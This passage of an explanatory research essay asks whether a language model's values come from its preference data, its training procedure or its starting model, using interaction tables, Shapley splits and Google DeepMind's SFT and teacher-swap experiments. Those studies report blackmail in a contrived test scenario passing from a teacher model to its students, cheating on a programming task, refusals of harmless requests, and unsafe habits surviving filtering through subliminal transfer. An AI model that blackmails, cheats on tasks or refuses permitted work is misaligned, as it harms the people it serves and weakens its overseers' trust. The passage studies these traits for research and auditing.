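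The same definition works for the dataset, the procedure and the starting model, as long as one specifies what replaces each. For the dataset, this matters because reversing the labels, shuffling them and collecting new ones from other annotators can have different effects.

The table gives the change in support for immigration in the small Llama model that Bhatia and colleagues trained on their opposed pairs.

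| | Opposing responses chosen | Supporting responses chosen | Effect of reversing the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| DPO | −0.06 | +0.53 | +0.59 |
| Effect of switching from PPO to DPO | −0.04 | +0.53 | |

If the two factors acted independently, the labels would have the same effect under PPO and DPO. The *interaction* measures how far the results depart from this. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies robot-control models, computes it from four outcomes: the result of both changes, minus the result of each change alone, plus the result of neither. Starting from PPO with opposing labels, this gives 0.53 − 0.00 − (−0.06) + (−0.02) = 0.57. Nearly all the extra support appeared only when supporting labels were combined with DPO. Here, "PPO" and "DPO" each refer to the method together with all its settings.

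The starting model is a third factor. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama version gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. More data reduced the difference, but in their experiments it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that reward models tend to favour text written by their own base model, whichever preference dataset they were trained on.

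### What a Shapley split hides

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, turns such a table into shares. *Compositional RL* (2026) applies it to teams of language models. One adds the members one at a time, records how much each contributes on joining, and averages over every possible order. No other rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- the shares add up to the total;
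- interchangeable members get equal credit;
- a member that never changes the outcome gets nothing;
- when two games are combined, each member's shares add.

In the immigration runs, going from PPO with opposing labels to DPO with supporting ones involves reversing the labels and switching the algorithm, which together raise the figure by 0.55. Reversing the labels first adds 0.02, and switching the algorithm then adds 0.53. In the other order, switching the algorithm subtracts 0.04, and reversing the labels then adds 0.59. Averaged over the two orders, the labels contribute 0.305 and the algorithm 0.245, or about 55% and 45% of the total.

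These percentages depend heavily on which conditions are compared. Going from PPO with supporting labels to DPO with opposing ones changes support by only −0.06. The same calculation then gives −0.305 for the labels and +0.245 for the algorithm, or 508% and −408% of the change.

The shares attributed to the labels and the algorithm also depend on which outcome is measured, so a single percentage for "values" would hide differences between outcomes. The change in neutrality was −0.06 for PPO with opposing labels and −0.51 for DPO with supporting labels. The algorithm accounts for 96% of that difference and the labels for 4%. In these runs, the labels largely determined which side the model took, while the algorithm and its settings largely determined whether it took a side at all.

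Researchers more often use Shapley values to divide credit within a dataset. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual approach, which treats each training example or dataset as a member and scores a subset by the performance of a model trained on it. This approach trains every model with the same procedure, so it cannot assign any credit to the procedure.

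Exact calculation also requires training a model on every subset of the data, or about a million models for 20 groups. Some methods use less compute by estimating the values during a single training run, but *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the existing version assumes plain gradient descent and does not carry over directly to Adam.

Even with a fixed procedure, the shares can depend on when training stops. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) calculated exact values for eight groups of arithmetic problems at intervals during training. For problems with five operators, examples with three or four operators contributed most of their value early, while examples with five dominated later. Some interactions between groups also changed sign as training continued.

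### Gemini without its later training

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tested how Gemini models behave without the training that follows SFT. They applied SFT with Gemini's usual data to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless and harmful requests, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had judge models look for various behaviours.

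The SFT-only models behaved much like the production models across these tests. This surprised the team, who warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. They also note that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false positives. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT sets most of a model's stances, and they cite this result as a sign that their finding extends to safety.

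The comparison shows that Gemini's training after SFT was mostly unnecessary for these behaviours. But it doesn't separate the effects of data from those of procedure, because leaving out a stage removes both. Reinforcement learning could also have influenced the model indirectly. If a model already trained with it wrote some of the SFT answers, the new model would pick up the effects of that procedure through its data.

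Retraining a large model without each stage in turn takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues estimate each stage's effect from a record of the original run. Their method adds up the approximate effect of each update on the final model, leaving out interactions between updates. Their error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow a stage, so early stages are the hardest to assess. In classifying photographs of faces, the correlation between their estimates and the results of actual retraining was 0.55 for the first of three stages and 0.84 for the last. They tested the method on image and text classifiers, not on preference training.

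### Swapping the teacher

A follow-up study by Google DeepMind separated the prompts in an SFT dataset from the answers. It examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3 and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original training data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. They then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

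Blackmail and date confusion persisted when the model trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on Olmo's data. Across the named teachers, the more a teacher showed a trait, the more its students tended to show it. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. The starting model seemed to matter too, because Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

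Next, the team mixed the two sets of answers. For date confusion, they singled out the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they singled out the 540 prompts for which either answer involved roleplay. The pattern was the same for both traits:

| Singled-out prompts (5–7%) | All other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Present |
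| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present, almost unchanged |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |

Swapping the answers removes Gemini's and adds Olmo's, while deleting the prompts only removes Gemini's. Deletion had almost no effect, so nearly all of the swap's effect must have come from adding Olmo's answers, which presumably taught the model a different way to respond in those situations. Gemini's answers to these prompts were enough to produce the trait when all the other answers came from Olmo, but they weren't necessary when the other answers also came from Gemini.

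The team suggests that a model trained on Gemini's answers picks up blackmail along with Gemini's readiness to roleplay, and that it infers date confusion because this fits so well with the rest of Gemini's behaviour. They call their results preliminary and do not know which features of the data transmit the traits. They chose the groups of prompts by guesswork, and the blackmail results were noisy. Almost every mixture they tried affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts that involved refusals, less than 1% of the data, increased it. Olmo probably avoids blackmail because it rarely recognises the opportunity, so its low score is weak evidence about its values.

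They also regard the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, which weakens that argument.

### Why deleting examples can fail

Many methods for tracing a behaviour to its training data estimate what would happen if a developer removed a few examples. Suppose either of two groups of examples is enough to produce a trait. Removing either group alone leaves the trait in place, so a method that tests one removal at a time assigns no credit to either. The Shapley value assigns each group half the credit, because it also counts the effect of adding a group to an empty dataset. Neither calculation estimates what would happen if the developer replaced a group with better answers.

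Filtering has the same weakness. Even if a developer deletes every conversation in which the teacher doubts the date, the student can still learn the habit from the rest. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that rewriting the teacher's doubting answers would work better, at least when a suitable teacher is available.

Filtering also works poorly against traits that have no visible examples. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed 39% to 84% of the output of teachers with unsafe habits, yet students still acquired the habits. With larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the habits still transferred. The paper suggests that there may be no particular examples to find, because imitating the teacher on anything moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

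Rewording the data doesn't always remove a teacher's influence either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which a teacher's attitudes still passed to students after the entire dataset was paraphrased. In *A balloon effect* (2026), fixing the particular values that carried a hidden preference did not make students independent of their teacher. In one case the effect reversed, and students of the teacher associated with ravens became more likely to name snails.

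A developer can reasonably conclude from such results that the answers in a dataset matter a great deal. It is harder to say whether the cause is the data or the procedure, because answers written by a preference-trained teacher are data for the student but also a product of the teacher's training procedure.

### The case for data

The best evidence for data comes from experiments in which changing the dataset has a large effect and changing the procedure has a small one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model on two datasets in two ways. One was SFT on the best response to each prompt. The other was DPO with the same responses as the chosen ones and the model's own fresh answers as the rejected ones. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

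| Dataset | SFT on the best responses | DPO with the model's own answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2 | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 35.8% | 37.6% |

Changing the dataset adds 17 to 19 points, while changing the procedure adds less than 2. The interaction is only 1.5 points, so it is meaningful to assign shares here, and the dataset accounts for at least 90% of the total whichever change comes first. But the comparison favours data, because the UltraFeedback set had nine times as many prompts and because the two procedures, as the paper proves, have nearly the same gradient when $\beta$ is small.

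The same paper also varied the quality of the responses under ordinary DPO, averaging three runs with different random seeds. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public preference datasets while keeping the DPO settings fixed. In four of them, only 70–80% of the labels matched an independent reward model's rankings. The team then built a new dataset, UltraMix, by selecting well-written prompts with consistent labels and balancing the mix of tasks. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the best of the five but gave the highest average score on all eight models they trained. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the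 largest gain over SFT was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where the score rose from 46.8 to 63.3. The study used only DPO, so it cannot show that data matters more than the algorithm.

The most direct evidence that stances come from the data concerns SFT. Bhatia and colleagues classified the relevant conversations in their two SFT datasets and found that 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The trained models leaned the same way. Reversing the preference labels also reversed the direction in which DPO moved the model on immigration, so the data is the first place to look when predicting which side a model will take.

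### The case for procedure

A dataset's average effect can conceal cases in which the algorithm matters a great deal. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets with both DPO and PPO. Averaged over all their tests, the choice of dataset moved the DPO models' scores by up to 6.3 points, while PPO beat DPO by an average of only 0.7. The safety scores give a different picture:

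| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |

PPO's average advantage on safety is 2.3 points, and almost all of it comes from the Chatbot Arena data. The model scored 91.8 on safety before preference training. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, training on their preferences made the model less safe, and the procedure determined by how much.

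Changing the procedure can also reverse a result, as when SFT and DPO moved Llama's use of headings in opposite directions. It can also determine whether a trait appears, as adapter rank did for the student models of the cat-loving teacher.

The argument is strongest when people disagree. In the colour example, more data from the same five people would not remove the difference, because RLHF converges on red and Nash learning converges on blue. A developer cannot say which colour the data supports before choosing a procedure.

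Many reported differences between algorithms may come from poor tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that most claimed advantages over DPO disappeared once they had tuned every method. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that DPO, SimPO and a length-adjusted DPO scored almost the same at their best settings, but that DPO's performance dropped sharply at slightly worse ones.

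These results weaken the claim that the loss function explains the differences more than the claim that the procedure does, since the settings are part of the procedure. They also concern the quality of answers, and it is unsurprising that methods tuned for the same quality score end up with similar scores. There is no such shared target for how often a model should take a side on immigration, so equally good models have more room to differ on it.

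### What developers would need to disclose

Djuhera and colleagues note that most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs. Publishing the pairs would help outsiders explain a model's values, but it would not be enough.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint, with its scores on the same value tests | Models can keep different values after identical training |
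| The pairs, the annotators' instructions and the method of choosing which responses to compare | The mix of comparisons can change which response wins |
| The author of each response, including a teacher model's own training | Students can pick up a teacher's traits from ordinary answers |
| Any filters, and whether the developer deleted or replaced the examples they caught | Deletion can leave a trait intact when replacement removes it |
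| The loss as implemented, $\beta$, learning rate, adapter rank, number of passes and stopping rule | Small changes to the settings can strengthen or suppress a trait |
| The reward model and its base model | A reward model inherits biases from its base model |
| The KL divergence from the reference model at the end of training | Two methods may differ only because one moved the model further |

Developers who cannot publish every preference pair for privacy or commercial reasons could still give an auditor access to checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Stance and refusal tests need only the model's answers, so the auditor could find out during which stage a value changed without seeing the data. To estimate each stage's effect as Zhang and colleagues do, the auditor would also need the optimiser's saved state and the full record of settings.

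### A minimal experiment

Checkpoints can date a change, but separating its causes takes new training runs. A small experiment could cross three factors:

- two starting models from different families;
- three sets of labels on the same opposed pairs, favouring support, favouring opposition, or assigned at random;
- three procedures, namely PPO, DPO on the fixed pairs, and DPO on the model's own samples.

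Training on random labels would measure how much a model drifts from the procedure alone. Comparing the two versions of DPO would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the source of the responses. The experiment has 18 combinations, or 90 runs with five random seeds each. Runs on a dataset the size of Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic one are short, so the experiment is practical with small models.

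Each procedure needs its own tuning on each starting model. A grid like that of Gorbatovski and colleagues, with 24 settings per method, would add 144 runs. The researchers should choose the settings by the quality of answers to ordinary questions, because choosing them by stance would build the desired result into the comparison. They should then use the chosen settings for all three sets of labels.

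The researchers should also compare models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Win rates can peak and then fall as this divergence grows, as they did for Tang and colleagues, so a comparison of final checkpoints can measure one method at its peak and another well past it. Saving checkpoints throughout training would let the researchers choose models with matching divergence. They should measure the divergence on the contested questions as well as on ordinary ones, because a model can change a lot on immigration and hardly at all on cooking.

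However, if DPO normally moves a model further than PPO does, matching the divergence removes a real effect of using DPO from the comparison. The researchers would need to report both the matched results and the results at each method's chosen stopping point.

Each combination needs several seeds because an interaction combines the noise from four results. If stance scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of an interaction with $n$ seeds per combination is $2s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 0.05$ and five seeds, that is about 0.045. An interaction of 0.57, like the one for immigration, would clearly exceed the noise, while one of 0.05 could easily be chance.

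The experiment should measure stance, refusal and sycophancy separately, since the labels might control one and the procedure another. For a given measure, "the values came from the data" would be a fair summary if reversing the labels had a large and similar effect under all three procedures and with both starting models.
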